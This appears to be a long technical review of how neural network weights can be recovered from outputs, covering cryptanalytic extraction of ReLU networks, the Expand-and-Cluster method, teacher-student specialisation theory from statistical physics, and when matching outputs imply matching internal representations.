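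The algorithm can calculate the weight between two neurons from the size of a bend. For example, the crease of the neuron ρ(ρ(x) + ρ(y) − 1) bends from the line y = 1 to the line x + y = 1. If the weight on ρ(x) were 3, the crease would bend to 3x + y = 1 instead. By following creases from one crossing to the next, the algorithm can work out each layer from the layers before it.

Rolnick and Körding prove that this works for almost all ReLU networks in which each neuron leaves a visible crease and the creases of every two connected neurons cross. In small experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. Some second-layer weights stayed unknown because the creases of the neurons they connect never met. This can be unavoidable, because if one neuron is always off when the other is on, the weight between them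 has no effect on the output. Adding noise to the network's outputs also defeats the method.

### Extraction as codebreaking

Cryptographers took up the problem because ReLU networks resemble block ciphers, which also alternate secret linear steps with publicly known nonlinear ones. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a network with 100,000 parameters using about three million queries and less than an hour of computation. But their method had to find which side of its threshold each neuron is active on, and the time this took grew exponentially with the number of neurons. In later tests, the method also failed to recover layers beyond the third. In *Navigating the Deep* (2025), Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues repaired several of the method's steps and extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. Their copies had a relative error below 0.04% on 73% of the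 input space.

These attacks need the network's raw numerical outputs to 64-bit precision, but many services return much less. In the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the predicted class, such as "dog" or "car". With ten classes, each answer gives at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information. Labels also narrow down the weights less than raw outputs do, because doubling every class score or adding the same number to all of them changes no label.

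An attacker who sees only labels can't detect most creases, because the label is usually the same on both sides. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024; Eurocrypt 2025) shows how to find creases by following the decision boundary, where the label changes. The attacker locates the boundary by taking two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halving the distance between them. The boundary is flat within each linear piece of the network and bends where it crosses a crease. Each bend therefore gives one point on some neuron's crease, and several such points determine the neuron's weights up to a factor.

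To find the active side, the attacker moves away from the crease in both directions. On the active side, the neuron's output changes and affects later layers, so the boundary tends to bend again sooner. This does not always happen, so the attacker takes a majority vote over many starting points.

Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on a network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They recovered the correct active side of every hidden neuron, and usually obtained the weights to 18 or more bits of precision. The experiment relied on information from inside the network, although the abstract presents it as extraction from labels alone. For each layer, they assumed perfect knowledge of the layers before it. They also computed gradients directly from the network, and their running time excludes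 sorting the bends by neuron, which would have taken weeks. The experiment is good evidence that the steps work at this scale when their inputs are accurate, but it does not show that an outsider could have carried out the whole attack. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) has since made the sorting step faster by several orders of magnitude.

### Neurons that almost never switch

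The attack can find a neuron's crease only if some queries turn the neuron on and others turn it off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on images of digits and clothing. Among the neurons that switched least often in each layer, the probability of finding one in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth. The number of bends the attack found for a neuron was roughly proportional to how often that neuron switched, so the number of queries the attack needs can grow exponentially with depth.

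An attacker can safely miss a neuron that is always off, since it contributes nothing. A neuron that is always on affects every later layer, so an attacker who leaves it out gets the later weights wrong. Such a neuron is effectively linear, so its weights combine with those of the next layer, and Ito and colleagues recover the combined effect from the next layer's creases. If a layer has several neurons that are always on, their individual weights remain undetermined because of the matrix symmetry that Grillo and Montúfar described.

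The resulting copy matches the original only while these neurons stay in their usual states. Exceptions are so rare that they matter little to someone who wants to steal a classifier. They could matter more to a safety tester, because a neuron that responds only to a rare trigger would look permanently off.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) describes the first complete attack on trained deep networks that uses only the networks' output labels. An updated version of the Eurocrypt paper had already described such an attack on an artificial network, but that network's specially constructed weights made it much easier to find the side of its boundary on which each neuron is active.

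Their main improvement replaces the walk away from the crease. The boundary changes orientation at each bend, and the neuron contributes to that orientation only on its active side. The alignment between the boundary's normal and the neuron's weights therefore varies more from bend to bend on that side. The attacker can calculate this variation from the bends already found, without new queries. In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, given accurate information about everything else, this method used 50 bends per neuron and correctly identified the active side for 506 of 510 neurons, compared with 337 for the walking method.

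The complete attack worked on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. It recovered every neuron except those that were active on at most 1% of random inputs, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random-noise images. The four-layer networks took about 5 billion queries each, while the six-layer networks took about 106 billion despite having only 4% more parameters. Both sizes have roughly 14,000 parameters, so a real label-only attack has been demonstrated only on networks far smaller than the million-parameter network in the Eurocrypt experiment.

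### Recovering a teacher from many students

Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh lack creases, the abrupt changes in slope that ReLU produces. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) instead recovers weights by training student networks to imitate the original, which works for both smooth functions and ReLU.

A student network of the same size as the teacher usually gets stuck in training before it matches the teacher. For one teacher with four inputs and four hidden neurons, none of 20 students of the same size reached zero loss. Wider students get stuck less often, but they contain neurons the teacher doesn't have.

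These extra neurons follow a pattern that makes it possible to remove them. An oversized student that matches the teacher exactly can split a teacher neuron σ(w·x + b) into copies that share its incoming weights w. It might also contain the pair 5σ(v·x + c) and −5σ(v·x + c), which cancel for any v and c. Another student will probably split the neuron differently and have a different v, but it must still contain w, up to a change of sign or scale for some activation functions. Weights that recur across students are therefore likely to be the teacher's. The method uses this in four steps:

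1. Widen the student until training brings the loss close to zero.
2. Train several students of that width from different random starts, using the teacher's numerical outputs.
3. Pool the first-layer neurons of all the students and group them by their incoming weights. Discard groups that are small or poorly aligned, and merge each remaining group into one neuron.
4. If there are more hidden layers, use the recovered layer's outputs as inputs for a new set of students with one layer fewer, and repeat. At the end, fine-tune the whole rebuilt network.

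Martinelli and colleagues tried this on 150 synthetic teachers designed to be difficult. Using students four times as wide as the teacher, they recovered 118 of the teachers, though seven of those recoveries had up to four extra neurons. Most of the difficulty came from teachers with many neurons per input, for which even wide students were slow to reach a low loss.

The method also worked on networks trained on real images. For a teacher with 256 hidden neurons trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the reconstruction had 258 neurons, and the average mismatch in weight direction corresponded to an angle of about one degree. For a teacher with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, the reconstruction had four extra neurons in its last hidden layer. The result was worse for a 64-neuron ReLU teacher trained on CIFAR-10, where the reconstruction had nearly twice as many neurons as the teacher.

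### Which queries are informative

In these tests on real images, the queries were mostly the teacher's own training images, so natural data can be enough to recover a small network. Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, found that it was not enough for a larger one. They doubled the MNIST teacher to 512 hidden neurons and again used all 60,000 training images as queries. The students' training loss was still low, at about 10⁻⁴, but their weights bore little resemblance to the teacher's. On images of clothing, the students' loss was about 5.

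Beiser and colleagues suspect that 60,000 queries are too few to determine 407,000 parameters. But each query returns ten numbers, 600,000 in total, so the count alone can't explain the failure, and the choice of queries also matters. In the next experiments, they expanded the set to 180,000 images in several ways and measured the cosine distance between each teacher neuron's weights and the recovered weights. This distance is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular.

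| Queries | Average distance | Distance for the worst neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Training images only | 0.715 | 0.903 |
| With random rotations | 0.0175 | 0.870 |
| With biased noise | 0.000000025 | 0.00000033 |

Rotating the images helped with most neurons but left at least one almost unrecovered. Flipping the images also failed, as did adding ordinary noise, which is as likely to darken a pixel as to brighten it. Biased noise worked almost perfectly. It either brightens every pixel of an image or darkens every pixel, by random amounts.

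Beiser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the queries vary each hidden neuron's input. Queries can recover a neuron's weights only if they move its input through the curved part of its activation function. Suppose a neuron has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, all equal to 0.01. Ordinary noise between −1 and 1 mostly cancels across the pixels and typically changes the neuron's input by about 0.16. Noise between 0 and 1 adds up and changes it by about 3.9. Real weights are not all equal, but the same effect occurs unless they sum to nearly zero.

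Good queries can partly make up for a lack of data. With only 5,000 of the MNIST images, the method recovered teachers of up to 32 neurons. Biased noise raised the limit to 256. Stitching patches of different images together in a three-by-three grid and then adding biased noise raised it to 512. A teacher of that size had about 80 times as many parameters as there were original images.

### Why ordinary imitation is different

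The successful methods depend on conditions that ordinary imitation rarely meets. The attacks on ReLU networks use inputs chosen to expose particular neurons, and the later ones also assume that the attacker knows the architecture. Expand-and-Cluster requires informative queries, numerical outputs, students at least as wide as the teacher, and a loss close to zero. In distillation, the student is often smaller than the teacher or has a different architecture, and engineers stop training when it performs well enough. The student's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it has recovered the teacher's weights.

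A copy can agree very closely with the original network without having the same weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined partial weight extraction with training on the original network's labels. When they stopped the search for active sides from using the original's weights, the search made more mistakes, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the original because training had compensated for the errors in the neurons. So in Ito and colleagues' experiment, the comparison with the true weights is better evidence of recovery than the agreement between labels.

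Large language models lack several of the necessary conditions. Cryptanalytic attacks move the input by tiny amounts to locate a crease, but language model users can only send text, which changes in discrete steps. The softmax function in attention isn't piecewise linear, so it produces no crease. Many services return only sampled text, without the precise scores that the most efficient attacks use. Large language models also have many thousands of times more parameters than any network in these experiments.

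A team that included Carlini recovered part of the weights of production language models in 2024, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover the weights of attention-based models from their outputs, but in a simplified setting. Neither result provides a way to recover all the weights of a full-sized language model from its answers.

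## How much data does a student need before its neurons match the teacher's?

Expand-and-Cluster recovered individual teachers from their outputs on particular sets of queries. Statistical physicists have studied the more general question of how many examples a student needs before its weights align with those of a typical teacher. They choose the teacher's weights at random, run the teacher on random inputs, and train a student on the resulting outputs.

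Treating networks and data as random makes large networks much easier to analyse, although real networks and data are not random. The error of a large student on random inputs depends on a few averages over its weights, and these hardly vary from one random training set to the next. The pressure of a gas similarly depends on averages over its molecules rather than on the position of each one.

### Overlap and error in a single neuron

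The simplest student is a perceptron, a single neuron that outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its N inputs is positive and −1 if it is negative. Call the student's weight vector wₛ and the teacher's wₜ. Their overlap is

R = wₛ·wₜ / (|wₛ| |wₜ|)

This is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. The data ratio α = P/N is the number of training examples P divided by the number of weights N.

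If every input is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0, the input vector is equally likely to point in any direction, and R alone determines the student's error. Each perceptron changes its answer at a plane perpendicular to its weight vector. If the weight vectors are at an angle θ to each other, so are the planes. The perceptrons disagree only on inputs that lie between the planes, in two opposite wedges of angle θ. Together the wedges cover 2θ of the full 2π, so the probability of disagreement is

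error = θ/π = arccos(R)/π

| Overlap R | Angle between weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 33% |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 14% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 4.5% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 1.4% |

The formula also gives the overlap for a known error rate, so a student that errs on 1% of new inputs must have an overlap of about 0.9995. Low error therefore implies here that the student's weights closely match the teacher's, except possibly in the length of the weight vector, which never affects a perceptron's answers.

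The student's errors have to be measured on new inputs. *Non-equilibrium physics* (Zhong, 2023) presents Elizabeth Gardner's calculation that a large perceptron with N weights can fit completely random labels on up to about 2N random inputs. Below that number, a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that the student resembles the teacher, or even that a teacher produced the labels.

Inferring the overlap from the error also requires knowing how noisy the teacher is. *A theory of learning with constrained weight-distribution* (Zhong, Lee and colleagues, 2022) considers a teacher whose weighted sum, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, picks up random noise of standard deviation σ before it determines the label. A student with overlap R then has an error of arccos(R/√(1 + σ²))/π. When σ = 0.5, a student with exactly the teacher's weights still disagrees with 15% of the labels,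 about as many as a student with an overlap of 0.9 would get wrong without noise.

How fast the overlap grows with the data depends on what values the weights can take. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found that when the weights vary continuously and the training error depends on them smoothly, the error on new inputs eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. When the weights can take only discrete values, the error can instead jump straight to zero at a critical amount of data. If each of N weights is either +1 or −1, there are 2ᴺ possible teachers, and each label rules out some of them until only the true one is left. This takes at least N examples, because a label carries at most one bit of information.

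Zhong and colleagues wanted to infer the wiring of a biological circuit from recordings of its inputs and outputs, so they asked whether partial knowledge of the teacher helps. Surprisingly, it can make the student match the teacher less closely. They forced each student weight to have the same sign as the teacher's and then trained for the widest possible margin between the two classes. The overlap dropped sharply after the first step, because this training soon set half of the student's weights to zero. Constraining the overall distribution of the student's weights worked better.

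### Why hidden layers break the link

A committee machine has a layer of hidden neurons and either adds up their outputs or takes a majority vote. The student's error depends on how much each of its neurons overlaps with each teacher neuron, and this error can be low even when no student neuron matches a teacher neuron.

For example, suppose a teacher adds the outputs of two hidden neurons with perpendicular weight vectors w₁ and w₂ of length 1. Their activation function is erf(z/√2), an S-shaped curve much like tanh. Suppose also that both neurons of a student have the same weights, 0.41(w₁ + w₂). Each student neuron's weight vector then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both w₁ and w₂, so neither student neuron matches one teacher neuron more closely than the other. But for Gaussian inputs, the student's mean squared error is only 3.5% of the variance of the teacher's output. The error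 is small because the activation function is nearly linear for most of these inputs, so the teacher's output depends mostly on the input's projection onto w₁ + w₂.

The mismatch gets worse as the teacher has more neurons. If the teacher has 100 perpendicular neurons, the best student of this kind has an overlap of 0.1 with each of them, but its error is only about 4.5% of the variance.

Training tends to pass through a state like this. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla solved the equations for two-layer students that learn by gradient descent and see each example once. With two hidden neurons in each network, seven numbers are enough to track all of training: the four overlaps between student and teacher neurons, the lengths of the student's two weight vectors, and the overlap between those two vectors. Saad and Solla point out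 in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* that the solution becomes exact as the number of inputs grows. Each example changes the overlaps by a small random amount, and the randomness averages out over many examples.

Reordering the hidden neurons leaves the function unchanged, so nothing at the start of training ties a student neuron to a particular teacher neuron. All the student neurons first move towards what the teacher's neurons have in common. The error falls and then stays almost constant. During this plateau the student neurons are nearly interchangeable, and someone watching only the error could easily think learning had finished. Small differences between the student neurons grow slowly until each student neuron lines up with a different teacher neuron, and the error falls again. Physicists call this last stage specialisation.

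Whether a student specialises also depends on how much data it has. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treat training as a random process that is more likely to end at weights with a low training error. In a committee machine, weight settings with specialised neurons fit the data best, but settings with interchangeable neurons are far more numerous. With few examples, the difference in fit is small, so training usually ends at one of the interchangeable settings. Each further example increases the difference, and beyond a critical amount of data, training usually ends at a specialised setting instead. This change, called the specialisation transition, is often abrupt.

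Most of these calculations relied on the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets that usually gives correct answers but does not prove them. In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) proved the results for committee machines under a technical assumption. They also gave an algorithm, approximate message passing, that in many settings learns as well as possible in a reasonable time. The earlier work lacked a provably efficient algorithm, which made its predictions hard to test, according to *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021).

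In some settings, however, Aubin and colleagues found that the data are sufficient for low error but the algorithm does not achieve it. They consider this strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can. If they are right, a student may fail to match its teacher's neurons even though its training data contain all the information it needs.

### What the best possible student learns

The classic committee machines have only a few hidden neurons. In 2025, a group of physicists extended the theory to networks whose hidden layers are about as wide as their inputs, beginning with Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*. They use the teacher-student setup that they trace to Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida's work of 1989. The teacher has d inputs and k hidden neurons, and computes

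y = (1/√k) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x/√d) + noise

Here wⱼ is the weight vector of hidden neuron j, and vⱼ is its outgoing weight, or readout. All the weights are random and the inputs are Gaussian. The network has about kd weights, so the number of examples n has to be of order d² to match the number of weights, and the data ratio is now α = n/d². In most of the experiments k = d/2, so α = 1 means two examples per weight.

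The student has the same architecture as the teacher. Its prediction is the average of the predictions from every possible weight setting, each counted in proportion to its probability given the training data. No other method has a lower mean squared error, so this student's error is a lower limit for every student trained on the same data. To test whether the neurons match, one draws a single weight setting from the same probabilities and measures how much its neurons overlap with the teacher's.

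Barbier and colleagues split the activation function into a linear part, a quadratic part and higher-order parts that are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs. Each part of the teacher's function depends on a different combination of its weights:

- The linear part depends on Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ, a single vector. With d = 200 inputs, this is 200 numbers.
- The quadratic part depends on the matrix Σⱼ vⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ, whose entries are sums of products of two weights. This is 20,100 numbers.
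- The cubic part depends on sums of products of three weights, which is about 1.35 million numbers.

With 200 inputs, α = 1 corresponds to 40,000 examples, which is plenty to learn the linear combination and enough to learn a good deal about the quadratic one, but far too few for the cubic one. But the teacher has only 20,000 hidden-layer weights, and these determine all the combinations, so a student that finds the individual neurons also learns the cubic and higher parts. Until then, those parts of the teacher's output are effectively noise to the student.

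The theory therefore predicts two phases. Below a critical data ratio, the student learns only the linear and quadratic combinations, and its neurons have essentially no overlap with the teacher's. Barbier and colleagues call this phase universal, because the error does not depend on the distribution of the teacher's hidden-layer weights. Above the critical ratio, student neurons start to align with teacher neurons and the error falls faster.

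How the student's error changes during training depends on the activation function. ReLU has a quadratic part, so a ReLU student's error keeps falling throughout the universal phase even though no neuron aligns. Tanh has no quadratic part, so once a tanh student has learned the linear combination, its error stays constant until it specialises, and then drops suddenly. In either case, an error below the lowest an unspecialised student could achieve would be evidence of alignment, but one would need the theory to know that threshold.

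### When the quadratic part is all there is

Many sets of neurons share the same quadratic combination, so it does little to identify the individual neurons. Suppose a teacher with activation σ(z) = z² has two neurons with equal readouts, and for some input their weighted sums are 3 and 1. The squares add up to 10. If we replace the weight vectors w₁ and w₂ with (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2, the weighted sums become 4/√2 and 2/√2, and their squares still add up to 8 + 2 = 10. This replacement preserves the sum of squares for every input, as does any other rotation that mixes the two vectors.

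If the weights come from a Gaussian distribution, which favours no direction, a student of such a teacher cannot specialise no matter how much data it has. However, Maillard and colleagues showed in 2024 that with noiseless labels and enough examples, the student learns the quadratic combination exactly and so predicts every output correctly without recovering the neurons.

The outcome changes if the teacher's weights are all +1 or −1 and the student's calculation takes this into account. Rotating the neurons usually gives weights other than ±1, which the calculation excludes, so the student can specialise. The function has not changed, so the neurons can be identified only because of the extra information about how the weights were chosen.

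### Which neurons align first

Barbier and colleagues locate the transition by comparing the free entropies of two groups of weight settings, specialised and unspecialised. A group's free entropy measures its total probability given the data, which depends on how well its settings fit and how many there are. The transition occurs at the smallest α for which the specialised group is at least as probable as the unspecialised one.

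This first analysis describes a single transition. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) shows that there can be many, because a teacher neuron with a large readout has more effect on the output and is easier to detect. For each readout strength v, the paper defines a threshold as the largest α at which the student's overlap with neurons of that strength is still zero. Stronger neurons have lower thresholds. Almost all the neurons align together if the readouts are equal, but there is an infinite sequence of transitions if the readouts vary continuously.

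In one example, half of the teacher's neurons have strong readouts of ±3/√5 and half have weak readouts of ±1/√5. The strong neurons produce 90% of the output variance, because variance scales with the square of the readout and each strong neuron therefore contributes nine times as much as a weak one. The student aligns with the strong neurons first, and with the weak ones only when α reaches about 5, or ten examples per weight. This second transition reduces the error only slightly, so the student already predicts well before it, when it has not matched half of the teacher's neurons at all. This could matter to a safety tester if a weak neuron is part of a mechanism that rarely affects the output.

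*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to teachers with several hidden layers. With two hidden layers, the student can learn something about the product of the two weight matrices without learning either matrix separately, much as it can learn the quadratic combination in a shallow network. The first hidden layer specialises first. According to the equations, the second layer can have a nonzero overlap with the teacher's only if the first layer does. In a tanh example with varied readouts, second-layer neurons started to align smoothly at around α = 2.8, beginning with those with the largest readouts.

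For three or more hidden layers, the calculations require an unusual activation function without linear or quadratic parts, such as tanh with its linear part removed. All the layers then specialise at the same data ratio, but their overlap with the teacher's layers decreases with depth. Matching a deeper teacher also takes more data per layer. So even if a student's early neurons match the teacher's, its later ones may match less well.

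Not all of these formulas are exact. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that they are exact for shallow networks whose activation has no quadratic part, and are confident that they are also exact for the deep networks with the special activation. The derivation for ReLU includes steps that may be approximations, although simulations closely match its results. For the purely quadratic network with Gaussian weights, the equations sometimes predict alignment that has been proved impossible. The order in which neurons align is therefore better established than the precise thresholds.

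### What training algorithms actually find

The best possible student averages over every weight setting, which is impossible for all but the smallest networks. Barbier and colleagues therefore tested what practical algorithms can do with the same data.

One algorithm was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weight settings according to their probability given the data. When they started it at the teacher's weights, it settled at the low error that the theory predicts for specialised students. When they started it from random weights, with readouts that took only a few values, it quickly reached the error of the universal phase and stopped improving. In smaller networks it eventually got below this error, but the time this took grew exponentially with the number of inputs. The specialised solutions had most of the probability, but the algorithm could not find them in a reasonable time.

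Adam, a standard training algorithm for neural networks, also got stuck. With ReLU teachers whose readouts were all equal, its error levelled off at twice that of the best unspecialised student. This is because the best unspecialised student averages over many weight settings, while Adam produces only one. That one behaves like a random draw from the same collection, and a single draw has twice the squared error of the average.

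Making the student wider brought its outputs much closer to the teacher's, but it did not reach the specialised solution. Barbier and colleagues trained students with up to 500 hidden neurons to copy a teacher with 100. A student five times as wide performed like the average of five draws, which has an error of 6/5 of the best unspecialised error instead of twice.

Expand-and-Cluster recovered teachers' neurons from wide students, but those students learned from noiseless answers and reached a loss close to zero, which stuck students never do. An exponential slowdown also matters less when there are few inputs. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but they show that a wide student can perform well by averaging.

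With two hidden layers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo got stuck at a different point, where it had recovered part of the first layer but none of the second. Adam did worse, and its error stayed at the level of a student with no specialised layer. Students with the same architecture and the same kind of data can therefore resemble the teacher to different degrees, depending on the algorithm.

It is less clear how common such obstacles are. Barbier and colleagues found no evidence that specialisation was hard when the readouts varied continuously, although they say larger experiments are needed. The readouts of trained networks usually vary continuously, so practical cases may be easier than the worst ones in the theory. Exponential growth in simulations also does not prove that every efficient algorithm must fail, though Barbier and colleagues conjecture that, for the hard teachers, none can do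 better than the best unspecialised student.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption of Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction is essential even for the perceptron. Suppose a teacher has weights (1, 1) and a student has weights (1, −1), so their overlap is 0. If the first input has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has one of 1, the first input nearly always determines the sign of both sums. The correlation between the sums is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.98, and the perceptrons' outputs differ on only 6% of inputs. With equal variances, they would differ on half. Low error on real data therefore implies similar weights only in directions where the data vary a lot.

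Barbier and colleagues tested more realistic inputs by shrinking MNIST digits to 12 × 12 pixels and feeding them to a random tanh teacher. The best achievable error was close to what the theory predicts for Gaussian inputs with the same correlations between pixels, except when there was little data. They attribute the gap to a few directions in which the images vary far more than in others. The test supports the theory's error predictions for correlated inputs, but only for a random teacher, and the theory does not yet cover correlated inputs for activations with a quadratic part, such as ReLU.

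Trained teachers depart further from the theory's assumptions, because training creates relationships between a network's weights, whereas the theory assumes each weight is drawn independently. The distribution of these independent weights does not affect the error in the universal phase, but it does affect when specialisation occurs. The best possible student is also given the correct distribution and noise level, which someone copying a real network would not know.

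Barbier and colleagues point out that large language models, like the networks in their theory, are trained on an amount of data roughly proportional to their number of parameters. This is a reason to study the regime, but the theory doesn't give a threshold for language models, which have a different architecture and learn from text.

Distillation usually breaks the assumption of matched architecture as well. When a student is smaller than its teacher, there are usually no weights that would let it reproduce the teacher's outputs exactly. Seung and colleagues call such a teacher an unrealisable rule. If the student has one neuron and the teacher has the two perpendicular neurons of the earlier example, the student's best fit points halfway between them, at 45° to each. More data brings the student closer to this direction but never aligns it with either of the teacher's neurons.

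## Do models with the same outputs have the same internal representations?

A student network can represent inputs in a way equivalent to its teacher's even if their neurons don't match. If two language models have identical outputs, mild conditions guarantee that their representations are equivalent, but only in the last layer before the output scores.

### What identical outputs fix

The last layer of a language model turns a text x into a vector h(x) of d numbers. A readout matrix V multiplies this vector to give one score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models whose last layers have the same width d and whose scores agree on every input, so that Vh(x) = V′h′(x). They also assume that both readout matrices have rank d, so every direction in the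 last layer affects the scores, and that the vectors h(x) span the whole d-dimensional space. Under these assumptions, a single invertible matrix G converts the first model's representation into the second's, with h′(x) = Gh(x) for every x.

The proof starts from the fact that V′ has rank d, so some matrix P satisfies PV′ = I. Multiplying both sides of Vh(x) = V′h′(x) by P gives h′(x) = PVh(x), so h′(x) = Gh(x) with G = PV. Substituting this back gives Vh(x) = V′Gh(x) for every x, and because the vectors h(x) span the space, V = V′G. If G sent some nonzero vector to zero, V would too, which is impossible because V also has rank d, so G is invertible.

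For example, suppose d = 2 and the first model's readout has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An input with the representation (3, 1) gets the scores 3, 1 and 4. A second model could give that input the representation (4, 1) and use the readout rows (1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), which produce the same three scores.

The matrix G can change every coordinate, length and angle, but it preserves whatever a linear probe can detect. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to detect a property, such as whether a text is toxic. For any probe w·h(x) on the first model, the probe with weights (G⁻¹)ᵀw on the second model gives the same number for every input. This holds even if the two models have different architectures below the last layer.

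Roeder, Metz and Kingma had already proved a version for models that agree on probabilities, in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020). Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so probabilities fix only the differences between scores. The proof therefore uses differences between rows of the readout matrix. It needs d independent differences, where d is the number of values in the last layer, so the model must have at least d + 1 possible outputs. Language models easily meet this requirement. For example, the smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 values in its last layer and chooses among about 50,000 tokens.

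The theorem does not apply to the XOR networks because they have too few outputs. Each has one output, so its readout has rank 1 and one direction in its two-neuron hidden layer does not affect the output. No invertible map relates the two networks' hidden vectors, because only the difference network's vectors distinguish 01 from 10. An image classifier with ten classes and hundreds of neurons in its last layer also has too few outputs. The theorem also does not apply when a student's last layer is narrower than its teacher's. The teacher's scores vary in d independent directions and the student's cannot, so the student cannot match the teacher exactly.

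The argument does not extend to earlier layers. The layers after an earlier layer compute a nonlinear function, F in one model and F′ in the other, so matching outputs mean only that F(h(x)) = F′(h′(x)), where h and h′ are the two models' representations at that earlier layer. Even if F′ has an inverse, h′ = F′⁻¹(F(h)), which need not be a linear function of h. If the later layers discard information, the two models may discard different information, and then neither representation determines the other.

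An experiment on GPT-2 is consistent with this. Roeder and colleagues fed about 2,000 sentences to the model's four sizes and compared the activations using canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds one direction in each representation so that the values along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this for further pairs. The mean correlation is 1 if one representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other. Roeder and colleagues found higher correlations between the models at the last layer than at any of the three earlier layers they tested. However, the theorem does not strictly apply to these models, because they differ in width and in their outputs.

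### When the outputs are only close

Two trained models almost never give exactly the same output probabilities. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which distillation often minimises. For one input, it is the sum over all outputs of p·log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for an output and q is the student's. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that even when this divergence is arbitrarily small, the models' last-layer representations can be far from linearly related.

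A small version of their construction has four classes of images and a last layer of width 2. All images in a class have the same representation.

| Class | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Ship | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Truck | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

In each model, the readout vector for a class has length ρ and points in the same direction as the representations of that class's images. When ρ = 3, both models give a cat image a 91% probability of being a cat. The teacher gives 4.5% to dog and 0.2% to ship, while the student gives 0.2% to dog and 4.5% to ship. The KL divergence between their outputs is 0.13. When ρ is raised to 10 and the representations are left unchanged, both models give the correct class a probability above 99.99%, and the divergence falls to 0.0005.

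No linear map turns the teacher's representation into the student's. Cat is at (1, 0) in both, so a linear map would have to keep ship, which is cat's negative in the teacher, at (−1, 0), but the student has ship at (0, 1). In the teacher, the sum of the two coordinates is positive for animals and negative for vehicles, so a linear probe can separate them. No straight line separates them in the student, because the animals lie on opposite sides of the origin, as do the vehicles.

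In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, the KL divergence between the models' output distributions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length of the readout vectors rose from 3 to 18, but the mean CCA correlation between their internal representations never exceeded 0.001.

The KL divergence misses the difference because it weights each output by its probability, so very unlikely outputs hardly count. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance that uses log-probabilities. They rescale each log-probability by how much it varies, then measure how much the gap between the two models varies across inputs and outputs. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε, where d is the layer's width. This guarantee is weak for wide layers. With d = 768, it is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065.

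Nielsen and colleagues' experiments with trained networks are less conclusive than their theorem. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers had almost equal test losses on CIFAR-10, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA correlation between their representations was only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. However, the KL divergence between the two models was 1.13, so their outputs were not close. The pair therefore shows that equally good models can have different representations, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. In another experiment, they trained small networks on artificial data and found that wider networks had closer outputs and more similar representations.

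### Matching scores instead of probabilities

Close scores are better evidence of similar representations than close probabilities are. Lee and Kondor show that if two models' scores differ by ε (root mean square over inputs), a linear map takes the first model's representation to within ε/σ of the second's. Here σ is the smallest singular value of the second model's readout matrix, which is the smallest change in the scores that a change of length 1 in its last layer can produce. If some direction barely affects the scores, σ is small and the representations can differ a lot along that direction. In the four-class example, the distance between the two models' scores is √2·ρ, so it grows from 4.2 to 14 while the KL divergence shrinks.

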